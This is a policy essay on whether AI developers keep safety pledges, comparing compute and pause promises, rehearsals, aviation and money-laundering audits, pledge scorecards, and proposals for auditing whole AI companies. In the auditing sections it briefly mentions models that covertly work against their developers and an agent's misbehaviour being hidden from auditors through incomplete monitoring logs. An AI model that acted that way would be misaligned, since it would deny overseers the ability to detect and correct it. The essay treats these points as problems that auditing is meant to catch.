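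This is close to what the 2023 policy promised, except that Anthropic itself chose the timing and length. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see when training starts. It accepts that the schedule probably did change, because the prospectus had already mentioned a delay of more than a month and a false statement there would carry legal risk. Commenters on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had simply reached a natural gap between training runs.

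If the delay was real, it weakens the argument that a company cannot afford to stop alone. OpenAI had also stopped training its GPT-6 Astra model for a little over two weeks, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. Neither case shows that a developer could survive a year's pause. But a developer that can withstand a six-week pause could promise one in advance, and outsiders could then rely on that promise.

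Amodei makes one larger promise in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which is that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei does not explain how the company would discover this. Stopping would be technically easy, but recognising when to stop requires the same immature science that made the thresholds ambiguous.

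Others argue that a pause can be useful even if rivals don't join. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) proposes pausing research into stronger AI as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiating an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, development would resume as slowly as possible without losing to China. A pause that ends if the talks fail has far smaller downsides than an open-ended one.

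### OpenAI's 20% of computing power

OpenAI's best-known safety pledge was to give its "superalignment" team "20% of the compute we've secured to date". It announced the team and the pledge on 5 July 2023. The team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, aimed to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people.

In May 2024 both leaders resigned and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune then reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that the team had never received close to 20% and that OpenAI's leadership had repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. OpenAI has not published figures showing how much computing power the team received.

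The number looked precise, but it allowed very different readings. Suppose, purely for illustration, that OpenAI had secured 100,000 chips by July 2023 and had 300,000 a year later. The pledge could have meant any of the following:

- 20,000 chips for the whole four years, which is 20% of the original stock;
- 5,000 chips a year for four years, which spreads that 20% over the period;
- 60,000 chips after one year, which is 20% of whatever OpenAI has at the time.

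The words "secured to date" rule out the last reading, though a casual reader could easily have missed this. In August 2024 Sam Altman described the commitment as "at least 20% of the computing resources to safety efforts across the entire company", which covers much more than one team's research into future systems. Depending on how OpenAI defines safety efforts, it might include the filters on an ordinary chatbot.

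By Fortune's account, the team received far less than was promised on any of these readings, so ambiguity alone does not explain the shortfall. OpenAI had the chips, but any it gave the team could not be used for products or for training the next model. Senior management controlled the allocation, not the people who had promised to do the research. Sutskever, the team's most powerful advocate, had lost his board seat after the attempt to remove Altman in November 2023. A clearer pledge would have named the number of chips, the dates and the person who had to release them.

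### Resources and time in the EU code

The safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI commits a developer to say who is responsible for managing severe risks and to give those people appropriate resources. These include staff, money, information and computing power, and the company's management body must oversee their allocation. If a similar commitment had bound OpenAI in 2023, Leike could have argued that the company owed his team computing power, and its directors would have had to oversee how it was allocated.

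A regulator oversees the EU's commitment, but the word "appropriate" weakens it by leaving the amount undefined. A team that receives 2% of a company's computing power cannot easily prove that it needed 5%. OpenAI's pledge did give a number, but it had no enforcement.

According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the chapter also requires developers to define in advance what level of risk they will accept, so that they cannot adjust it just before a launch. But they choose the level themselves and have to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only in limited circumstances. A company could therefore fall behind on its commitments without the public noticing.

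When the code appeared in July 2025, the European Commission acknowledged that signatories might need time to implement it fully, and gave the cybersecurity measures as an example. The AI Office would not necessarily treat a signatory that fell short at first as having broken its commitments, but would assume good faith and offer help. This is very close to what Chayes and Chayes recommended for treaties.

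The Commission's statement set no deadline for signatories to catch up. Giving them time is safer now that the AI Office can enforce the AI Act, because a signatory that never catches up risks a penalty.

### How much tolerance?

Before leading the work on version 3.0 at Anthropic, Holden Karnofsky argued for tolerating flaws in early safety commitments. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) compared these commitments to the first version of a product, which a company releases with known flaws and then improves. He thought waiting for rigorous standards could take decades. He suggested that critics focus less on the lack of rigour and more on how often companies revise their frameworks and whether they resolve the open questions.

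Revisions can tighten or loosen a rule, though, and a company under commercial pressure will more readily conclude that a rule was too strict than that it was too lax. Mowshowitz adds that public anger was the old policy's only real enforcement mechanism, so outsiders who forgive every change remove that mechanism.

Suppose a developer gains 5 in goodwill by promising a safeguard and loses 10 if it fails to deliver. Promising is worthwhile only if the developer is more than 50% sure of success. If it loses 20 for failing, it has to be more than 75% sure, and some honest developers with a fair chance of success won't promise. If there is no penalty, a developer with a 5% chance will promise as readily as one with a 95% chance, and the public can't use the promise to tell them apart. Some penalty is therefore necessary, but a very harsh one leaves the public with only the safest promises.

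Outsiders can be more lenient about a late safeguard if the developer holds back the model that needs it. A company that promised Level 4 security by June but has only reached Level 3 can reasonably ask for more time. Its case is much weaker if it trains the more dangerous model in June anyway, because the public then bears the risk of the delay while the company benefits. The AI Office could apply the same test to signatories still working on their cybersecurity.

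A developer can also state its doubts when it makes a promise. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method for finding ways around its biological and chemical weapons filters, one at least as good as all the participants in its public reward programme combined. It aimed to finish by 1 January 2027 and described its confidence as moderate. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it finished on 6 October, by its own assessment. Meeting one goal three months early could mean that the company worked hard or that the goal was easy. A longer record that included missed goals, with reasons, would help outsiders judge which was the case.

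## Checking ability before relying on a signature

A developer needs years to build a record of met and missed goals. A government, rival or large customer that has to decide sooner whether to rely on a signature can ask the signatory to prove, before signing, that it can do what the document requires. The White House Accord reversed this order, with a timetable for hiring auditors about two months after the signatures.

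### Six steps before a signature

Imagine a developer that is about to promise to stop a training run within 24 hours if an outside evaluator finds that the model could help someone make a biological weapon. Anyone who means to rely on that promise could ask for six things:

1. *Proof of mandate.* The company secretary provides the board resolution that approves the promise, certifies that it is still in force, and names the person who may sign. A parent company or foundation that can replace the board confirms that it has seen the text.
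2. *A list of decisions.* The company writes down every decision that the promise requires and who makes it.
3. *Contracts with outsiders.* The company shows the clauses that oblige its cloud host, evaluators and contractors to do their part.
4. *A gap analysis.* The company compares each requirement with what it has today, and gives a date and a responsible person for everything missing.
5. *A budget and staff.* The company names the people who will do the work, and the money and computing power it has already released to them.
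6. *A rehearsal.* The company does the hardest part once while an outsider watches.

Even this one-sentence promise requires many decisions: whether the evaluator's finding is sound, who tells the data centre to stop, whether other runs based on the same model stop too, and who may start them again. Each decision needs a named person and a deputy, since the finding may arrive at a weekend. If a scheduling program or an AI agent runs the machines, the list should also name the person who can override it. A short memo can fill any gaps before signing. If gaps remain, two executives may discover during a crisis that each thought the other would decide.

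The third and fourth steps can reveal problems that no executive had considered. The cloud contract might give the host two days to act on an instruction, which alone would break the 24-hour limit. The evaluator might need to test partly trained versions of the model, but the company's secure access might work only for finished ones. The budget step guards against disputes like the one over OpenAI's superalignment team, where outsiders could not tell how many chips the company owed or who had to release them.

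A company may not want to show a rival the documents that support its promise, and some of what they contain, such as its security arrangements, should stay private. It could show them to a law firm that both sides accept. The firm would report only whether the documents exist and match the promise.

### Rehearsals

The signatory supplies all the documents in the first five steps, so the rehearsal may be the first evidence that the signatory does not fully control. Aircraft makers already carry out rehearsals like this. American and European rules require the maker of a new large airliner to show that a full cabin can empty within 90 seconds with half the exits unavailable. In 2006 Airbus got 873 people out of an A380 in 78 seconds, though one volunteer broke a leg.

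To rehearse a training halt, the observer picks the day and sends the order through the channel specified in the promise. The observer records when the order was sent, when it reached someone who could act on it, when the chips stopped, and whether any automatic program restarted the job. Power readings or the cloud host's records are better evidence that the chips stopped than the developer's own dashboard. The cost is modest because training software regularly saves its progress, so the company loses little besides idle time. If 100,000 chips cost $2 an hour each, a six-hour halt costs $1.2 million.

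Withdrawing a model that customers already use is harder. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, and decided within days to withdraw it. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the full rollback took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable. OpenAI also had an earlier version ready to replace the update. A developer could rehearse a withdrawal by moving a small share of its traffic to an older model and asking one cloud host to do the same. A developer that has published a model's weights cannot keep a promise to withdraw them.

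A rehearsal is evidence of a company's ability to stop a training run and its control over it, but gives little evidence of its willingness. A company that halts a run for six hours might still refuse to stop for six months while a competitor launches. Real events can be better evidence than a drill. OpenAI showed that it could stop training a model when it did so after the Hugging Face break-in.

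### How aviation audits governments

Governments have tested each other's ability to carry out agreements for much longer. All 193 member states of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for air travel, have joined the treaty behind its safety standards. After accidents rose in the late 1980s and 1990s, ICAO launched the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme in 1999 to check whether governments could enforce those standards. Its auditors examine each country's aviation authority, which is responsible for checking the airlines.

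According to ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach*, auditors work through a standard list of questions, 790 of them in the edition they used from 2022 to 2024. They skip any that don't apply, such as questions about aircraft design in a country that designs none, and mark the rest satisfactory or not. The result is a percentage called *effective implementation*:

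effective implementation = satisfactory questions ÷ applicable questions × 100

A state that satisfies 490 of 700 applicable questions therefore scores 70%. Each question belongs to one of eight "critical elements", which ICAO also scores separately:

| Critical element | Average in 2014 (%) | Average in 2024 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Aviation law | 73.9 | 78.3 |
| 2. Detailed regulations | 65.8 | 74.9 |
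| 3. An authority with staff and money | 60.8 | 72.6 |
| 4. Qualified technical staff | 48.5 | 63.2 |
| 5. Technical guidance and tools | 63.8 | 71.7 |
| 6. Licensing and certification | 69.4 | 74.0 |
| 7. Surveillance of licence holders | 58.6 | 63.1 |
| 8. Resolution of safety issues | 55.1 | 57.1 |

The first five elements mostly cover the means to oversee airlines, and the last three cover the use of those means. Over the decade, scores for the first five rose by an average of 9.6 points and scores for the last three by 3.7. The gap is widest in western and central Africa, where states averaged 83% for their laws and 36% for fixing the problems they found. A developer's safety framework corresponds to the first two elements, so an outsider who reads only the framework learns about the part that aviation authorities find easiest.

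ICAO announced in July 2026 that the worldwide average for 2025 was 69%. The decimals in such figures are not very reliable. The programme's report gives 68.67% for the end of 2024, while a paper that ICAO (2025) prepared for its Assembly gives 67.71% for the same date.

An average can also hide one dangerous fault among hundreds of trivial ones, so ICAO separately flags any "significant safety concern". At the end of 2024, nine of these remained open in six states: Bhutan, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Ecuador, Liberia, Russia and Zimbabwe.

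ICAO's *Internal Audit Report on the Aviation Safety Audit Process* (Jackson, 2021) found several weaknesses in the programme. ICAO had not examined 34% of states in more than five years. Follow-up missions recheck only the questions a state failed, so they can raise its score but not lower it. ICAO's regional offices had targets for raising scores in their regions, and their staff sometimes joined the missions that checked the improvements, although headquarters made the final decision. The programme measured its own success only by its activities, such as the number of audits, and not by results.

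ICAO has not solved the problem of old scores. ICAO's *USOAP Insight* (2026) reports 20 activities and seven postponements in 2025. At that rate, it would take almost ten years to reach every member once. The newsletter describes a new study group on how to focus the audits more on outcomes, and the official in charge wants to explore time limits for old results.

### Do the scores predict accidents?

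States with higher scores tend to have fewer deaths. *International Standardization Compliance in Aviation* (Spence, 2013) found that fatality rates fell as compliance with ICAO's standards rose, whatever a state's wealth or the size of its airline industry. The journal version, published under the same title (Spence, Fanjoy and colleagues, 2015), also linked fatalities to compliance, but linked them to national income and population as well. An early ICAO safety report that the Flight Safety Foundation quotes found a correlation between scores and accident rates.

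None of this shows that the audits prevented accidents. A state that can pay for inspectors can probably also pay for better runways and radar. ICAO itself credits the long fall in fatal accidents to its audits and other factors, including better technology.

Canada's results are a reason not to read too much into one state's score. Its ICAO audit score fell from 95% in 2005 to 65.1% in 2023, below the world average, yet the auditors found no significant safety concerns. Canadian airlines had nine accidents and no deaths in 2024, according to Transport Canada's *Deputy Minister's appearance at the Committee of the Whole* (2025). The department stressed that the audit does not directly measure safety. It has an interest in saying so after a bad score, but the accident figures support it. ICAO also revises its audit questions from time to time, so the 2005 and 2023 scores may not be fully comparable.

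By contrast, Nigeria's score rose from 70.23% to 91.45% after a validation mission in 2026, as Omobola reported in the newspaper Vanguard. The rise is good evidence that Nigeria fixed faults, but weaker evidence that it would still pass the questions it had passed years before, because missions of this kind do not recheck them.

Accidents are also too rare to test most scores. The world had four fatal airline accidents on 38 million flights in 2025, or about 0.11 per million. At that rate, a country with 100,000 flights a year would expect one roughly every 90 years, so a decade without a crash is almost no evidence of how good its inspectors are. Similarly, no AI developer has caused a catastrophe, and a careless one could have the same clean record as a careful one for years. Checks on ability are therefore worth having even when nobody can prove how well they predict disasters.

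### Separate grades for laws and results

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing, gives countries separate grades for two things that ICAO's overall percentage combines. *Technical compliance* covers laws and institutions. Assessors rate a country on each of 40 recommendations as compliant, largely compliant, partially compliant or non-compliant. *Effectiveness* covers 11 results, such as whether the authorities confiscate criminals' money, and assessors rate each as high, substantial, moderate or low. A country can do well on technical compliance and badly on effectiveness if it requires banks to report suspicious payments but its authorities never read the reports.

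The FATF's *Report on the State of Effectiveness and Compliance with the FATF Standards* (2022) found that 76% of countries had satisfactory laws and institutions, up from 36% in 2012. Countries did much worse on results. For example, 52% had adequate rules for finding out who really owns a company, but only 9% did this effectively. These figures come from near the end of the last full round of evaluations. The current round began in 2024 and puts more weight on results.

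Even the second grade measures crime only indirectly. In *Anti-money laundering effectiveness: assessing outcomes or ticking boxes?* (2018), Ronald Pol argued that many of the FATF's "outcomes" are really activities, such as investigations and prosecutions. The United Kingdom received some of the best effectiveness ratings of any country in 2018, while its National Crime Agency estimated that criminals might be laundering more than £100 billion a year through the country. The ratings and the estimate could both be right, since a financial centre attracts dirty money however good its police are. Nobody knows how much money criminals launder in any country, so nobody can properly test whether the ratings predict it. The assessors are mostly officials from other governments, and the members discuss the ratings before adopting them, so diplomacy can affect the results.

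A bad evaluation can be expensive because it can put a country on the FATF's public "grey list" of countries with serious weaknesses. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021), by the IMF economists Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold, estimated that listing cut the flow of foreign capital into a country by an average of 7.6% of its GDP. Countries therefore have a strong reason to improve, or to appear to have improved.

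*AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and Schuett, 2021) describes two common ways for a certificate to fail: the holder doesn't do in practice what the certificate stands for, or the holder does it but still doesn't achieve the goal. The FATF's second grade protects fairly well against the first failure, but neither system protects much against the second. An AI version should at least copy the separate grades, with one for a developer's written policy and another for what happened in its rehearsals.

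### Certifying countries for AI

Robert Trager and colleagues proposed in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023) that states set up an International AI Organization to certify jurisdictions, rather than companies or models, against minimum standards for overseeing AI. Trager's group modeled parts of it on ICAO, the FATF and the International Maritime Organization.

The organisation would rely on its members to put pressure on uncertified countries, because it would have no power to punish anyone. Members would refuse to import goods whose supply chains include AI from those countries, and would refuse to export specialised chips to them. A country might have to adopt both restrictions to be certified. Aviation already works partly this way. ICAO cannot ground an airline, but the US Federal Aviation Administration stops a country's airlines from opening new routes to the United States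 if it finds that the country falls short of ICAO's standards.

Certifying countries would let fewer secrets cross borders, because national officials would go on inspecting their own laboratories and the international body would examine those officials. A state could also check whether its partner had the laws and inspectors to keep a promise before relying on it. The United States does not currently have the laws and inspectors to keep a promise to stop a training run.

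The main difficulty, as that failure suggests, is that trade pressure works best on countries that others can do without. Of the six states with open aviation concerns, only Russia is a large market. In AI, the United States and China matter most, and a country that cut itself off from either would suffer badly. The proposal would probably work better for bringing in a third country that wants chips than for disciplining the two leaders. But an organisation with only a handful of important jurisdictions to examine could visit each one every few months, which ICAO cannot do.

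*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of proposals made since 2023, instead recommends a treaty that sets a threshold of computing power, above which developers would face audits of their models, information security and governance. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development. This would put the checks much closer to the dangerous work. But the treaty would depend on each institute having enough skilled staff and the legal power to order a pause, so somebody would still have to check that an institute had both before other signatories relied on it.

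### The Accord's audit promise in numbers

For one company, keeping the Accord's promise of an external audit depends on at least five things. The probabilities here are invented for illustration:

| Condition | Probability | Evidence that would raise it |
|---|---|---|
| The signer had a mandate | 0.95 | A certified board resolution |
| The board supports the audit | 0.90 | Minutes in which the board accepts the likely cost |
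| The auditor can read the monitoring logs | 0.80 | A trial in which the auditor opens real logs, including a contractor's |
| The auditor is qualified | 0.70 | A contract with named staff who have tested similar systems |
| Someone has the power to fix faults | 0.85 | A rehearsal in which a planted fault delays a release |

The auditor gets the lowest figure because the Accord doesn't define a qualified one. It also provides no common auditor for all six companies, as Business Standard pointed out. If the five conditions are independent, the chance that all of them hold is:

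0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.70 × 0.85 ≈ 0.41

They are probably not independent, but we can calculate the lowest and highest possible answers without assuming anything about how they are related.

Suppose that of 100 such promises, 5 lack the mandate, 10 lack board support, 20 lack the logs, 30 lack a qualified auditor and 15 lack the power to fix faults. In the worst case, no promise has more than one of these failures, so 5 + 10 + 20 + 30 + 15 = 80 promises fail and 20 succeed. In the best case, all the other failures occur among the 30 promises that lack a qualified auditor, so 70 succeed. The share of promises that succeed is therefore between 0.20 and 0.70.

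The audit needs all five conditions, so its chance of success can't exceed that of the weakest one, the 0.70 chance that a qualified auditor is available. Improving that figure helps much more than improving the mandate. If the conditions are independent, raising the auditor's figure from 0.70 to 0.90 raises the audit's chance of success from 0.41 to 0.52, while making the mandate certain raises it to 0.43. Once the auditor's figure is 0.90, access to the logs becomes the weakest condition and limits the audit's chance of success to 0.80.

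A company is likely to offer proof of whatever is easiest to prove, usually the signatory's mandate, so anyone relying on the promise should ask about the auditor first. Aviation offers a partial model. States may hand some oversight tasks to a regional body shared with their neighbours, and ICAO now runs a voluntary programme that scores these bodies. A state can check a body's score before trusting it with inspections.

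### If there is no time to check

An obvious objection to these checks is that they take too long. The Accord had six signatures about a week after the first conversation. A proper check would have taken longer than the negotiation, and by then the president or the companies might have lost interest. Small developers would also struggle to pay for rehearsals that cost Google very little.

The objection is correct that delay has a downside, and a rough calculation shows how large it can be. Suppose an agreement would be useful for the next 24 months, and a three-month check would raise its chance of working from 0.41 to 0.60 by exposing faults that the company then fixes.

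- Signing at once without a check gives 0.41 × 24, or about 9.8 months of expected protection.
- Checking first gives 0.60 × 21, or 12.6 months.
- If there is a 30% chance that the deal collapses during the check, that falls to 0.70 × 12.6, or about 8.8 months, which is worse than signing unchecked.
- Signing at once and checking during the first three months gives 0.41 × 3 + 0.60 × 21, or about 13.8 months.

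The last option is a staged commitment. Its weakness is that a company which has already collected the praise for signing has less reason to let the checkers in, so the agreement needs to hold something back until it does. For a developer, the natural thing to hold back is permission to release its next, more capable model. A schedule might look like this:

| When | What the company must do | Who confirms it |
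|---|---|---|
| On signing | Publish the board resolution; hold back any more capable model | Anyone can read it |
| Day 30 | Name the auditor and hand over the list of decisions | The other parties |
| Day 60 | Let the auditor read the monitoring logs | The auditor |
| Day 90 | Rehearse a halt and repair a planted fault | An outside observer |
| After day 90 | Release the model, if it has passed every stage | The other parties |

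Any developer can meet the first stage, and if it later misses the day-60 deadline, its model's release is delayed. The Accord also sets deadlines, but a company that misses one faces no consequences. A small developer could be given more time to complete the stages.

There must also be enough people to check milestones. After an ICAO audit, a state writes a corrective action plan for each fault. According to Jackson, 36,407 of these plans were open in June 2021. States considered 11,097 of them complete, but ICAO had never assessed 6,250 of the plans, and some states complained that their work had not changed their scores. ICAO reported that in 2025 the auditors recorded 2,862 new findings and closed 985. Under an AI agreement with six signatories and four milestones each, observers would have only 24 milestones to confirm, but they would have to confirm them within weeks and would need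 to be under contract before the first company signed.

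## Audits and the record of kept and broken pledges

AI companies made voluntary safety commitments to the White House in 2023 but hired no outside observers to confirm that they kept those commitments. Researchers later had to score each company using whatever the company had chosen to publish. The scores therefore reflect what the companies disclosed at least as much as what they did, and only an auditor with access to a company's internal information can distinguish the two.

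### Scoring the 2023 White House pledges

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed check of those commitments. The researchers scored the fifteen companies that signed in 2023 and Apple, which joined in July 2024. The eight commitments were too vague to score directly, so they split them into 30 yes-or-no indicators that kept the original wording. For example, the commitment to protect model weights became three indicators: cybersecurity for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which employees have access.

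The team judged 16 companies on 30 indicators each, for a total of 480 judgements. Two researchers made each judgement separately, supporting it with a source and a quotation, and the whole team discussed any disagreement. The team used only documents that the companies had published by 31 December 2024, and ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis.

The average score was 54%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven of the sixteen scored zero. The paper's results section gives averages of 53.3% overall and 22.9% for weights, but the 22.9% can't be right. Since none of the companies earned full marks, the five that scored above zero could have earned at most 10 of the 48 available points, or 21%.

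A zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly, so a company could keep most of the others without telling anyone. It might have a good reason for silence, since a detailed account of how it guards its weights would help someone steal them. Some zeros for weight security are even weaker evidence of a broken pledge, because several signatories, such as Palantir, mainly build products on other companies' models and had few valuable weights to guard, and Meta gave away the weights of its main model.

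The scores can also be too generous. Companies averaged 92% for marking AI-made audio and images, partly because those that make neither passed automatically. The team gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company also did something that undermined it. Meta earned the child-protection point by working with two child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms makes child abuse harder to detect.

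The two scorers agreed on 363 of the 480 judgements, or 76%, but two people answering at random would agree about half the time. OpenAI's lead over Anthropic, which scored 80%, came from a single indicator and means very little. The 21-indicator gap between OpenAI and Apple is too large to blame on the scoring, though it could mostly reflect differences in what they publish.

One indicator, whether the company empowers its trust and safety team, bears directly on authority and capacity. To earn the point, a company had to identify such a team and show that the team had adequate resources or the power to deal with risks. Only Google and Inflection did. Most of Inflection's staff had left for Microsoft in March 2024, so much of the team described in its documents may no longer have been there.

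These scores don't measure whether signing changed anything. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69% and the eight that signed in September averaged 45%, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's ordinary practices already fitted the commitments better. They suggest that signatories publish a report about six months after signing to make it clearer what the pledge changed. For the Accord, that would be the end of March 2027, but its timetable includes no such report.

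### Who published a framework after Seoul

The main promise from the 2024 Seoul summit was easier to check because it called for a public document. Each company was to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Sixteen companies made the promise in Seoul and four joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve that have published a framework. A companion page, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists six that have not: 01.AI, Inflection, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM published only a summary of its existing practices, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

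The Midas Project, a watchdog group, set a stricter test with its Seoul Commitment Tracker, which compares each company's policy with each part of the promise. According to the group's press release, carried in Journal of Cyber Policy as *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025), most of the sixteen companies, including Mistral, Meta and xAI, had not fulfilled every part by the deadline. Meta had published a framework earlier that month, which was enough to meet METR's test but not the Midas Project's.

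A company can also publish late, or publish on time and then not do what the document describes. xAI released a draft framework in February 2025 and promised a final version within three months, but took until August. Google already had a framework when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, but did not publish the model's safety documentation until weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused it of breaking its Seoul promise. Google said the March release was experimental, although the public could already use the model.

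### Letter grades from the Future of Life Institute

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, publishes a broader assessment, the *AI Safety Index* (2026). For the July 2026 edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, from risk assessment to governance. They used public evidence up to 3 June, including press reports, and answers to a questionnaire that five of the companies returned. For the first time, xAI did not return it.

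| Check | What earns a good score | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Company documents that show a 2023 pledge in action | Anything a company does without publishing it |
| METR's list | A published safety framework | Weak or ignored frameworks |
| Seoul Commitment Tracker | A policy with every part that the company promised | Whether the company follows it |
| AI Safety Index | Good safety practice, in the experts' judgement | Whether the company had promised it |

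Five of the Accord's six signatories also signed the 2023 commitments, and the institute graded five of them in 2026:

| Accord signatory | 2023 pledges, evidence to December 2024 | Safety Index, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | C |
| Anthropic | 80% | C+ |
| Google | 77% | C |
| Meta | 67% | D+ |
| Nvidia | 50% | Not graded |
| xAI | Did not sign | F |

The companies rank in a similar order in both assessments, but their results differ. Meta satisfied two-thirds of the indicators for its 2023 pledges but got a D-plus from the institute's panel. Both results can be right, because the pledges required fairly little and the experts graded against what they thought a responsible developer should do. Z.ai, a Chinese company formerly called Zhipu, has no published framework, yet it finished above xAI, which has one. The panel gave xAI the better grade on frameworks, a D against a D-minus,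 but failed it on current harms, where Z.ai got a C-minus.

The index has weaknesses as a record of whether companies keep their promises. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute keeps the individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether a C means the experts agreed or is an average of A's and F's. The indicators include whether a company answered the institute's own questionnaire and whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by the institute, that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe. A company can decline to endorse the statement without breaking any promise.

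The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or voided promises to pause on their own if a model approaches a danger threshold, and that some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Wang's team could not have caught most of these changes because its evidence stops in 2024. A company may even raise its score for keeping promises by dropping the ones that are hard to keep.

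All of these projects share one limit. The institute concedes that it has to assume that official company reports are truthful.

### Auditing a company instead of a model

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that auditors use private information to check a developer's safety and security claims, and judge its practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The auditors would examine the whole organisation, because a model that passes its tests can still cause harm if thieves steal it or managers ignore the results. The audit would also cover models that the company uses only internally.

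The proposal grades audits by *assurance level*, which is how much confidence an audit justifies:

1. At level 1, the auditor examines particular systems for a limited time and relies heavily on information from the company. This is the best that the industry does now.
2. At level 2, the auditor sees more private information, takes less of what the company says on trust, and looks at risks across the company.
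3. At level 3, the auditor makes still fewer assumptions and covers the full range of systems, procedures and risks.
4. At level 4, checking is continuous, and the auditor can rule out the possibility that the company is deceiving it about anything important.

Suppose a developer gives its auditor clean monitoring logs that leave out the machines where an agent misbehaved. A level 1 auditor would probably accept the logs. At level 2, an engineer might mention the missing machines in an interview, or the auditor might notice that the logs account for too little computing power. A level 4 auditor would need proof that the logs cover every machine, which nobody can yet provide. The proposal recommends level 1 as a starting point for advanced developers generally and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leaders. It describes levels 3 and 4 as not yet feasible.

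The levels matter here because authority and capacity only come into view above the first. The proposal lists the kinds of evidence an auditor might need, and each answers a different question about a promise:

| Evidence | What it can test |
|---|---|
| The model and its internal workings | What the model can do and how it behaves |
| Training processes | Control: whether staff and AI agents follow the promised procedure |
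| Records of who gets computing power | Capacity: whether the safety team has what it needs |
| Governance records, such as board minutes | Authority and final say: who approved the promise and who can reverse it |
| Staff interviews | Whether the documents match what people do |

An auditor with OpenAI's allocation records could have determined in an afternoon how much computing power the company gave its superalignment team. Examining only the models would not have revealed this.

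Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to expire. An auditor might confirm in March that a company's filters cover every conversation with its contractors. If the company connects a new contractor system in April, the finding no longer holds, and the auditor should have said in the report that such a change would void it. Brundage and colleagues suggest combining occasional deep reviews of things that change slowly, like governance, with automatic monitoring of settings that change daily.

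Several of the proposal's 48 authors work for organisations that assess AI companies, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. They know the practical obstacles better than most people, but their employers would gain from a rule requiring audits of every large developer. The authors warn that auditing could become a "checkbox exercise".

### What developers let outsiders see

Some developers have already allowed assessments that cover more than a single model. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, participating companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR assessed each company as a whole and plans to repeat the exercise periodically, whether or not anyone is about to release a model. Each company decided which of its private information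 METR could disclose. That condition is understandable, but it means readers of the public report can't know what a company withheld.

OpenAI's arrangement is newer and more contentious. On 12 September 2026, after the break-in at Hugging Face, Sam Altman promised that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" inside the company. On 16 November the company announced four of them in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*:

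| Assessor | Task |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice |
| METR | Assess alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run |
| Transluce | Look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Goodfire | Analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as offering some of the resources its own researchers use, such as source code, training data and unfinished versions of models. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that Apollo is sending to work inside OpenAI for four months.

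The assessors' access is still much narrower than an employee's. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI chooses which staff Apollo may speak to and can withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. If any other employee approaches Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, pointed out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. She also thought only two of the four could talk to employees at all.

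These limits matter most for the questions about people. A model's hidden tendencies may show up in its training records, but a warning that managers dismissed is more likely to be in a chat message or in the memory of someone who is not on the list.

OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to other staff. Tomek Korbak, who had been the technical contact for two of the outsiders investigating the Hugging Face attack, called Altman's September promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly. OpenAI had recently dismissed him and two other employees who worked on safety, so he may hold a grudge, but the published terms support the factual part of his criticism.

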